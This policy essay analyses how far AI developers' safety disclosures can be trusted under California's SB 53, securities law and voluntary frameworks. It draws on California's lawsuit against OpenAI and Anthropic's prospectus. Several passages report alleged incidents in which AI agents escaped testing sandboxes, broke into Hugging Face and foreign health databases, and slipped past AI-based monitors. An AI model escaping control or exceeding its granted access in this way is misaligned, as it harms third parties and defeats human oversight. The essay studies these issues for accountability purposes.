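Employees are the people most likely to discover a lie about an internal model. Suppose 20 employees know that a statement is false, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 33%, compared with about 10% if only five know. Real employees influence each other, so the true figures would differ. A lie about a company-wide practice is therefore riskier than one about a test that a small team ran.

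SB 53 legally protects some employees who report a violation of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. Companies must also provide an anonymous way to report, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a guide on the forum LessWrong. The attorney general must summarise whistleblowers' reports for the governor and legislature each year, without identifying anyone.

The special protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. A contractor or an engineer in another department who notices that a system card is wrong may have to rely on more general employment law.

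Records help investigators prove an employee's allegations. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted versions of the documents they publish, so the attorney general can subpoena one and compare it with the public version. Without that rule, a company could permanently delete the embarrassing paragraphs it had redacted.

Several features of SB 53 weaken deterrence, including its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Lawmakers added the exception while the bill was under consideration, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It protects honest developers from fines for their mistakes, but dishonest developers can also invoke it in court.

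A developer may also sincerely believe something false because it didn't look hard enough. METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. If such a monitor misses an escape, the company may announce in good faith that there wasn't one. A foreign government that relies on the announcement is as misinformed as if the company had lied. Fines can reduce this problem only if courts treat weak monitoring as unreasonable.

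Under SB 53, a developer caught making a false statement can be penalized only if the attorney general decides to sue. A French agency with proof that a Californian developer had lied about its security could send the proof to the attorney general, but it couldn't bring the case under SB 53 itself.

A company can avoid the penalty by saying less. Commenters on the LessWrong guide disagreed about how much this matters. One thought the penalty would do more good than harm if the law also forces companies to make detailed enough statements about catastrophic risk.

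### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, not on SB 53. (A watchdog group had earlier accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.)

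The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It isn't specific to AI, so Bonta can challenge a misleading assurance about laboratory security without showing that it concerned a "catastrophic risk" as SB 53 defines the term. Public nuisance covers interference with rights that many people share. Bonta considers using the internet without attacks from OpenAI's experiments to be one of those rights.

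The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public when it said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. Bonta alleges that the company broke its internal policies and continued despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the break-in OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. No court has ruled on these allegations.

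The complaint says OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained unauthorised access to foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. If so, some foreign governments have a more direct interest in OpenAI's candour than they may have realised.

Incident counts are the most useful figures for judging voluntary disclosure. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A foreign official who took the public count as complete would have missed at least 53 incidents, about two-thirds of the total.

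The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI lied. Many of the unpublished incidents may have been minor, the two counts may be based on different definitions of loss of control, and OpenAI may have been planning to publish more. A list of 27 incidents is a false statement only if OpenAI presented it as complete.

OpenAI gave investigators a much higher figure than it had given the public. This is some evidence that legal pressure can make companies disclose information that they leave out of voluntary reports. But the pressure came from an investigation, not from the routine reports that SB 53 requires.

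Investigators apparently wanted much more. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to supply details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that the company responded to subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that's accurate, a subpoena raises the chance of detecting false statements by less than one might hope. The lawsuit gives the state more ways to get evidence, including questioning witnesses under oath, but this could take years.

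OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company cited its detailed technical report, a separate independent report it commissioned and published, and its notifications to affected organisations. OpenAI also said it had created a framework for finding and disclosing more cases. It argued that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and promised to keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

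The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. At that rate, 200 violations by each would come to $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. The total would depend on how the court counted violations, because a misleading assurance might count once, or once for each of the many customers who relied on it. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. Those orders could easily cost OpenAI more than the fines.

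The suit also made the figures public. OpenAI had made its admission to the attorney general's office, where foreign governments couldn't see it, but Bonta then put it in a complaint that anyone can download. Xinhua reported both figures within a day.

### What a prospectus adds

American securities law punishes false statements much more heavily than SB 53 does. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including a prospectus that describes the risks to investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact necessary to keep it from being misleading.

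SB 53 excuses a reasonable mistake made in good faith. By contrast, a company that sells shares on a false prospectus is generally liable even if its mistake was honest, and lying in the prospectus can be a crime. The company's directors, the executives who signed the prospectus and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, came under these rules when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It then sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

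If the truth about a false safety claim pushed the share price down to $73 and every buyer still held their shares, they would lose $9.8 billion. With the same 10% chance of detection and punishment, the expected cost of the lie is $980 million, nearly 10,000 times the Californian figure. This exaggerates the danger somewhat, because the shares ended their first day at $97.17 and buyers can't claim this kind of loss until the price falls below $83. Anthropic could also reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the fall.

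False statements are also more likely to be detected. Any investor who bought the shares can sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on one official. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties over $1 million. A foreign government could sue if its sovereign wealth fund had bought the shares, but only over the fund's losses, not over other harm, such as a cyberattack on its hospitals.

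The law encourages companies to warn investors about almost everything, because a warning is a defence if things go wrong. Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). They total 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). The company risks little by warning in general terms that AI might endanger humanity, so officials shouldn't treat such a warning as a confession.

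Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus considerably plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it says little about the risks to everyone else. This follows from the purpose of a prospectus, which is to inform investors. A danger that falls entirely on foreigners and wouldn't affect the share price may not be material to investors, so the company can leave it out.

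The specific changes between versions are more informative than the general warnings. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up. Anthropic revised its description of this risk twice in 15 days:

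| Filed | Can Anthropic spot an acceleration in time? | Has it met the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice until afterwards | No warning that it was about to |
| 2 November | In the past it had not noticed until afterwards | It "may imminently" meet it |
| 10 November | The same admission | Yes, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress |

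*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the warning added on 2 November, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares all three versions.

The change in the middle column replaced a hypothetical risk with an admission about the past. American courts have let investors sue companies that warned of something as a possibility when it had already happened. This may explain the revision, though Anthropic gave no reason for it. A foreign government should find the admission more useful than the original warning, because it means Anthropic's own reports of acceleration may come late.

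The determination in the last column seems to have appeared only in the securities filing. Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from the previous day, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, but calls this assessment uncertain. Both documents can be accurate, since the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's overall progress. But an official who read only the card could easily have concluded that Anthropic hadn't met the threshold.

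Anthropic was about to sell shares, so the threat of lawsuits gave it a strong reason to correct anything out of date. METR had also put pressure on the company, so that threat may not be the whole explanation. On 5 November METR published a review concluding that Anthropic's public risk report for August understated the acceleration. The public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

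The admission that Anthropic had met the threshold may also have appealed to investors. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus presents using AI to improve AI as the core of Anthropic's plan and says the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. Foreign officials therefore can't believe the admission on the grounds that it was against the company's interests, and its credibility depends more on the penalties Anthropic would face if it were false.

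Anthropic's determination would be hard to prove false because it was based on expectations, and the filing doesn't identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement doesn't become a false statement of fact just because it turns out wrong. Investors can still sue if the company didn't hold the opinion, or if the opinion was misleading because the company left out facts about its basis. To sue over such an omission, they would need to know what Anthropic's forecasts were based on, and Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment.

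Now that its shares are trading, Anthropic has to keep filing reports with the SEC. These usually carry less liability than a prospectus, because investors who sue over them generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Anthropic's next annual report will therefore deserve a little less trust than its prospectus.

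## What is lost when disclosure becomes compulsory

When a law requires every large developer to publish a safety framework, officials can no longer learn anything from a developer's decision to publish one. Careful and careless companies both comply, an outcome known as pooling. A receiving government's loss depends on how well publication distinguished the two groups before the law, and on how many careless companies will risk making a false statement under it.

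### One reassurance under three sets of rules

Imagine 200 developers, half of them careful. Each can publish a reassurance, meaning a specific statement that it tests its models thoroughly and controls the dangers it finds. Officials who know nothing else about a developer start at 50%. (The publication rates are invented.)

| | Careful developers that publish it | Careless developers that publish it | Chance of care if published | Chance of care if missing |
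|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Unenforced mandate | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Enforced mandate | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. Under the enforced mandate, 95 careful developers and 30 careless ones publish the reassurance, so the chance that a developer that publishes it is careful is 95/125, or 76%. Five careful developers and 70 careless ones don't publish it, so the chance that a developer that doesn't publish is careful is 5/75, or about 7%.

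The unenforced mandate is the worst of the three for officials, because they lose the information they had under voluntary disclosure and gain nothing. Under the enforced mandate, a reassurance is slightly less convincing than a voluntary one, but its absence is much more alarming. If officials trusted every developer that gave the reassurance and distrusted the rest, they would be right about 160 of the 200 developers under voluntary disclosure, 100 under the unenforced mandate and 165 under the enforced one.

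Under a mandate, a developer that offered no reassurance would rarely do so by staying silent, because silence breaks the law. More often, it would publish a framework admitting that its testing is limited, which SB 53 allows.

The 30% figure matters most. If more than 35% of careless developers lied, officials using this simple rule would make more mistakes than under voluntary disclosure. The figure depends on the penalties, the chance of detection and the wording, since anyone can safely make a statement too vague to be false. ARI's complaint that California can't systematically verify compliance suggests that SB 53 is some way from the enforced case. Officials' beliefs also depend on their own estimate of the figure. A government that thinks California would never punish a leading developer should use a figure close to 95%, and its belief will stay near 50% whatever the company publishes.

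The 20% figure is just as open to dispute. If customers and investors pushed 60% of careless developers to publish voluntarily, a voluntary reassurance would raise belief that a developer is careful to only 57%, and officials would lose little under a mandate. All 16 companies that made pledges to the White House described their models' capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations, so officials would lose almost nothing if disclosing capabilities became compulsory, and potentially much more if disclosing safety testing did.

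The example also holds the number of careful developers fixed. If a law makes some careless developers improve, officials should start above 50%.

### What developers did as the deadlines approached

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety. The index found that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions. Officials can therefore no longer distinguish these five companies by whether they have a framework, though they can still compare what the frameworks contain.

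The American laws were especially likely to cause pooling because legislators set the legal minimum at existing practice. CSIS finds that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and several competitors, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, already did. Publishing a framework, previously a way to stand out from less open developers, became a legal duty.

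But voluntary disclosure might have become less informative anyway. Anthropic argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Five months later it dropped its own implied promise to pause, which suggests that the worry was reasonable. A mandate should be compared with what voluntary disclosure would have become under commercial pressure, which nobody can observe.

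### Anthropic's two documents

A careful developer can still stand out by doing more than the law requires. Anthropic makes this difference unusually easy to see by keeping its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and Anthropic says it reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

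| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control, including automated AI research; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Main contents | Risk tiers for models, safeguards, protection of model weights, response to incidents | Risk Reports every three to six months, public safety goals, outside review in some cases, a roughly yearly outside check on procedure |
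| If Anthropic breaks it | California can seek up to $1 million per violation | Presumably no fine under SB 53 for the breach itself, but a false statement about it could be illegal |

The legally required compliance framework covers more dangers than the voluntary policy. Anthropic explained in July 2026 that the thresholds in its voluntary policy don't include cyberattacks, so an official worried about AI agents hacking hospitals would need to read the compliance framework.

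The voluntary policy goes further in reporting and outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to admitting when a model poses significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Each Risk Report must also describe any safety goals Anthropic missed and noteworthy cases in which it departed from the safeguards in its previous report. At least 200 employees get the unredacted version and could notice if the public one was misleading.

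Voluntary reporting is a credible signal of care to the extent that a careless company would have more to hide. METR, for instance, used the private version of Anthropic's August risk report to criticise the public one. A company with more serious problems to hide would have had more reason to refuse METR access.

The extras are useful to officials only while they last, and Anthropic changes them often. The July policy was the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. Some changes since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) strengthened the policy. For instance, the company must now disclose the existence of every redaction, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can demand an outside review.

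Other changes weakened it. In February, all employees with regular clearance were supposed to see the unredacted reports, but under the July version most of them may get a lightly redacted one. The February version also covered internal models that posed significantly greater chemical or biological risks than public ones. In July, Anthropic narrowed the requirement to risks from misalignment and automated research, so the company no longer has to report on an internal model just because the model would be unusually helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

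Anthropic's compliance framework has followed its voluntary policy. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in the voluntary policy on 26 May and in the compliance framework on 8 June. It changed the voluntary policy again on 8 July, and on 24 July it revised the framework's threshold for automated research to match. The policy's dates come from its change log. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, reproduces the framework's change log, which gives the other dates. California can hold Anthropic to the thresholds in its framework, but Anthropic chooses them and can change them within weeks.

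Outsiders can also trace the history of the voluntary policy more easily. Anthropic lists previous versions on its website, several with the changes marked. But *Silent Revision* found that the first three versions of the compliance framework were no longer on the site that hosts it. Officials could learn from the change log that Anthropic had revised a threshold, but they could not compare the old wording with the new.

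Compulsion may also make companies less candid about their failures. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It faced few consequences for admitting this because the policy was voluntary. A developer that made a similar admission about its SB 53 framework could be giving the attorney general evidence for a fine.

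A developer therefore has a reason to limit the legal document to commitments it is sure to keep and leave its more ambitious promises in a voluntary one. Anthropic, however, says it separates the two to keep its voluntary policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. Either way, officials can read the voluntary policy to learn what the company aspires to and the compliance framework to learn what it can be fined for breaking.

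### How audited reports support voluntary claims

A mandate can also make voluntary disclosures more believable, an idea accounting researchers call the confirmation hypothesis. Suppose a chief executive predicts that profits will rise by 10%. Investors can't check the prediction at the time, but an audited report will later show what happened. An executive who expects this has a reason to predict honestly, which gives investors more reason to believe the prediction.

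In *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012) tested the idea using audit fees to measure companies' spending on verification. Companies that committed to higher fees made more frequent, specific, timely and accurate forecasts, and investors found these forecasts more informative. Additional tests suggested that the risk of lawsuits didn't explain the pattern.

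Companies partly choose how much to spend on auditors, however, so openness might lead to higher fees rather than the other way round. Frankel, Kalay and colleagues, in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, partly avoided this problem by studying former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. These companies had to change auditors, and afterwards they made forecasts more often. This is better evidence, though Andersen's former clients may also have had an unusual need to win back investors' trust.

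It's unclear how far this applies to AI. In a 2010 summary of their research, Ball and colleagues warned against extending the results to other voluntary disclosures, particularly non-financial ones. Audited accounts can directly confirm a profit forecast, but most other claims can't be tested as clearly.

Some claims by AI developers can be roughly checked against later evidence. If a developer predicted in January that its next model wouldn't be able to hack a well-defended company, a mandated report of test results in June could confirm or contradict that prediction, but no test result could settle a claim that the company has a strong safety culture.

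The confirming report also has to be reliable and visible to the people who heard the original claim. SB 53 doesn't require auditors to check transparency reports, and California keeps incident reports confidential. Suppose a developer announces that its agents rarely escape, and then files 40 incident reports with the state. A foreign government can't see the contradiction, although California can. The foreign government still benefits indirectly if the developer expects California to act on the contradiction, because the developer then has a reason not to make the claim.

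### Support for the law as a signal

Companies' lobbying before a law passes is also informative. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Meta lobbied against SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and opposed New York's RAISE Act through several affiliated groups. xAI had taken no public position on SB 53.

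In principle, support for a disclosure law distinguishes careful companies from careless ones, because a company that already tests and reports its risks would have less to change. But endorsing the law adds to a company's expected costs only to the extent that it makes passage more likely. If a law would cost a careless developer $50 million, and its endorsement made passage one percentage point likelier, endorsing would have an expected cost of $500,000. Many companies would pay that to be seen as responsible.

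Endorsing SB 53 required especially little change from Anthropic if, as it said, the bill mostly formalised what it was already doing. The law could also burden less prepared competitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that Anthropic has previously used calls for regulation to set itself apart from rivals that lobby against oversight. Anthropic's 2026 call for governments to be able to block releases is a somewhat stronger signal than its support for SB 53, because such a power could stop Anthropic from selling a model. Officials would still need to know what Anthropic supports when legislators draft the details.

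Opposition is just as hard to interpret. Meta argued that SB 1047's safety requirements were too broad and could hinder innovation, and a careful company could sincerely believe that. Even Anthropic, when it endorsed SB 53, criticised the earlier bill for its "prescriptive technical mandates". A company's position on one bill is therefore weak evidence. A government would learn more from a company's consistent support for rules that would be expensive for it to follow.

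### Why a mandate can discourage testing

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that a duty to disclose can make companies less willing to investigate their own products. If an AI developer runs fewer tests for this reason, it has fewer results to disclose.

In one model of product disclosure, each company doesn't initially know how dangerous its product is, but can pay to find out. Under voluntary disclosure, it can publish good news and hide bad news. Buyers grow suspicious when a company says nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never investigated. Under mandatory disclosure, a company that investigates must publish whatever it finds, so buyers take silence to mean that it didn't investigate.

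Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe, which would earn its developer a reputation of 100, or dangerous, which would earn a reputation of 0. Testing is cheap for half of the developers and too expensive for the rest.

- Under voluntary disclosure, the developers that test and find their models safe say so and get 100. The silent group consists of untested models, worth 50 on average, and half as many models that failed their tests, worth 0. Officials should therefore give a silent developer 33. Testing offers an even chance of 100 or 33, an average of about 67, so it's worth 33 points more than not testing.
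- Under mandatory disclosure, testing offers an even chance of 100 or 0, an average of 50. A developer that doesn't test also gets 50, so testing gains it nothing.

In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, a company still gains from investigating when disclosure is mandatory, because it can set a better price once it knows the risk. But it always gains less than under voluntary disclosure, so fewer companies investigate.

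A mandate reveals more of what companies know, but voluntary disclosure encourages them to learn more, so either regime can be better overall. Polinsky and Shavell couldn't find a simple rule for when one effect outweighs the other. The balance also depends on who pays for harm. If companies had to compensate every victim however careful they had been, buyers wouldn't need to know the risks, and the two regimes would be equivalent. A foreign hospital that loses its patient records to an escaped AI agent can't count on such compensation.

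In the model, voluntary disclosure has the advantage of bringing out more good news, so buyers can use safe products that they would otherwise have avoided. Foreign governments worried about attacks mainly need the bad news, which companies in the model hide when disclosure is voluntary. The argument against mandates is therefore weaker for these governments than for buyers, unless developers that discover a danger also fix it quietly.

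AI developers also have commercial reasons to test. They want to know how well a model writes code, and testing this also reveals something about how well it could hack. Developers are probably most tempted to skip tests with little commercial value, such as those for whether a model would help build a nerve agent or sabotage the system that monitors it.

A law can reduce this temptation by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly regulate how companies investigate, but regulators rarely know enough to do so. American rules required bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for flammability but not for poisonous smoke.

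California sets no minimum for safety tests, so a developer that doesn't want to know whether its model could help build a nerve agent can promise fewer tests in its framework and then truthfully report that it did everything it promised. The EU makes this harder by requiring developers to evaluate systemic-risk models.

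## Why mandated disclosures become vague

A law can force a developer to publish a safety framework, but the developer usually still chooses the words. As a hypothetical example, it might promise "We test every model for at least 200 hours before release" or "We test every model appropriately before release." An employee with a timesheet could prove that the company had broken the first promise, but almost any testing would satisfy the second.

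Suppose the company releases ten models a year, intends to test each for 200 hours, and has a 5% chance of falling short on each one. If it promises 200 hours, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of breaking that promise at least once a year. If each breach has a 50% chance of drawing a $1 million fine, the precise promise has an expected cost of $250,000 a year, while the vague one costs almost nothing. Even a careful company therefore has a reason to prefer the vague wording. Once careful and careless developers both write "appropriately", officials can't use the word to tell them apart.

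Precise promises also expose a developer to a greater risk of bad publicity and other lawsuits than vague ones do, and these probably worry a large developer more than the fines. SB 53 sets no minimum for what a developer promises in its framework, so a developer can also avoid the risk of breaking a promise by leaving it out.

Laws that punish omissions, such as the EU's rule on incomplete information and American securities law, instead lead cautious lawyers to mention everything in general terms. Officials can therefore expect promises that commit companies to little under California's law, and long lists of warnings in a prospectus.

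### Forms of defensive wording

Most of the examples below come from AI developers' safety policies. The list of risks comes from a gun maker's annual report, which *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) quotes as typical boilerplate.

| Form | Example | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Discretionary verb | OpenAI's April 2025 framework: it "may" adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Whether it will, and by how much |
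| Undefined threshold | The same framework: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much risk OpenAI would accept |
| Conditional safeguard | Anthropic's February 2026 policy: it will match its rivals' safety if it has strong evidence that they can all contain catastrophic risk | Whether the condition will ever hold |
| List of every conceivable risk | Remington Arms, 2009: losses from "weather and other Acts of God" | Which risks are likely |
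| Unexplained redaction | Anthropic's February 2026 policy: no duty to reveal that every redaction exists (the company has since added one) | What is missing, and why |

AI frameworks tend to have the opposite problem to Remington's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they cover only some kinds of risk and typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits that are normal in aviation and nuclear power.

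Not all of this vagueness is a legal tactic. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that when every developer's framework has the same gap, the underlying science may be immature. If nobody knows how to measure the chance that a model will sabotage its developer's research, an honest company can't promise to keep it below one in a million. An official who sees the same vague passage in five frameworks therefore learns little about any one of the companies. If four developers give a number and the fifth doesn't, the official has reason to ask the fifth why.

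### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

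The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards. The group also faulted OpenAI for not clearing up any confusion in the rules before the release.

OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the Midas Project had misread it. The dispute comes down to when the safeguards become compulsory:

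- **The Midas Project's reading:** when a model has high cybersecurity risk.
- **OpenAI's reading:** when a model has high cybersecurity risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

OpenAI set out its reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It then had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

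Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, whether the safeguards were compulsory depended on a judgement that outsiders couldn't check. A reader in another country had only the text to show what OpenAI meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, disputed that the text was ambiguous.

OpenAI could have avoided the argument by revising its framework before the release. That would have made clear which rule applied, though it might also have looked as if OpenAI was lowering its standards to get a product out. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies write their own plans and change them as needed.

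The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the complaint appears to have followed by early December 2026, and the state's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on other laws. Developers therefore still don't know how a court would treat an ambiguous framework. American courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. If they interpreted frameworks the same way, vague wording would put the developer at risk instead of protecting it.

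### What judges and regulators reward

Research on other industries can show whether vague wording protects companies. Since 2005, the SEC has required most public companies in the United States to describe their main risks in their annual reports, and it tells them to be specific. A separate 1995 law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts came with "meaningful" warnings. Congress said at the time that boilerplate wouldn't count.

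Boilerplate warnings seem to protect companies quite well in court. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2018) examined 144 lawsuits, involving 231 annual reports, in which a judge had ruled on whether a company's warnings were good enough. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of vagueness lowered the chance of a ruling against the company by 13.7%, and the same move in length lowered it by 7.6%.

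Some of the rulings help explain this. One judge approved a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical" to language a higher court had accepted. Another noted approvingly that the warnings ran to more than eight pages.

The SEC's staff were also less likely to criticise a company whose warnings resembled those of others in its industry, although the effect was only about 0.5%. When Cazier and colleagues read 200 of the SEC's letters to companies about risk warnings, they found that the SEC asked for a risk to be added in 57 and removed in only seven. These requests help explain why the lists grow. Lori Zyskowski, a securities lawyer, told FEI Daily that fear of lawsuits also makes companies want their warnings to cover as much as possible.

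These are correlations. Companies with vague warnings may have written better warnings in other respects or faced weaker cases, and the 144 lawsuits leave out companies that nobody sued. Still, this is the most direct evidence that vagueness benefits companies.

### Results that count against the boilerplate thesis

If compulsion mainly produced empty text, risk warnings should have become less useful after the 2005 mandate. Nelson and Pritchard (2014) tested this in *Carrot or Stick?* by following 181 companies at high risk of a securities lawsuit and 112 at low risk from 1996 to 2010. Before the mandate, the high-risk companies already had a reason to publish good warnings, because the warnings could protect them in court, while the low-risk companies had little reason to do so.

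| Median | High risk, voluntary years | High risk, mandatory years | Low risk, voluntary years | Low risk, mandatory years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | about 2,250 | about 5,380 | about 240 | about 2,620 |
| Overlap with previous year's text (1 = identical) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Years of education needed to understand it | 21.4 | 21.7 | 23.0 | 20.9 |

(The word counts are conversions from the logarithms that Nelson and Pritchard report.)

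The mandate changed the reluctant companies most. They wrote about 11 times as much, in somewhat plainer language, but kept copying from the previous year. The overlap between one year's text and the next fell sharply in 2005, when they had to write new text, and then quickly returned to its old level. For comparison, two unrelated companies' warnings typically have an overlap of about 0.01.

The reluctant companies' text also became more useful by one measure. Before the mandate, longer warnings from low-risk companies were associated with calmer share prices over the following year, whereas informative warnings should predict more volatile ones. After the mandate, longer warnings were associated with more volatile prices in both groups. The improvement isn't clear-cut, though, because the length of warnings then had no significant link in either group to a second measure, how strongly a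 share moves with the whole market.

Campbell and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from 9,076 annual reports. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it, and what they wrote matched the kinds of risk they faced. For example, when a company's debt was higher by 10% of its assets, it devoted about 1.5 percentage points more of its risk vocabulary to financial risks. Share prices were also more volatile after unexpectedly long warnings, which suggests that investors learned something from them. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the warnings are not boilerplate on average, though they accept that more specific ones might be even better.

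These findings are compatible with the evidence from the courts. A warning can be vague in every sentence and still be informative through its length and choice of topics. But detecting this requires warnings from thousands of companies and share prices to compare them with. An official reading the safety frameworks of a dozen AI developers has neither, so they need the individual sentences to be informative.

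Nelson and Pritchard's results also suggest that the threat of a lawsuit doesn't always make companies vague. During the voluntary years, the companies most exposed to lawsuits wrote longer, more up-to-date and more readable warnings than other companies, apparently because they expected courts to protect only meaningful ones. SB 53 offers no similar reward, because its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects a vague statement at least as well as a precise one.

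### How much specific wording is worth

*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measures the specificity of the risk-factor sections in 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. It uses software to count names of people, places and organisations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money, then divides the total by the number of words. "Our Chinese factory depends on Microsoft" scores higher than "one of our sites depends on a supplier". The risk-factor sections averaged about five specific items per 100 words, fewer than the rest of the annual report.

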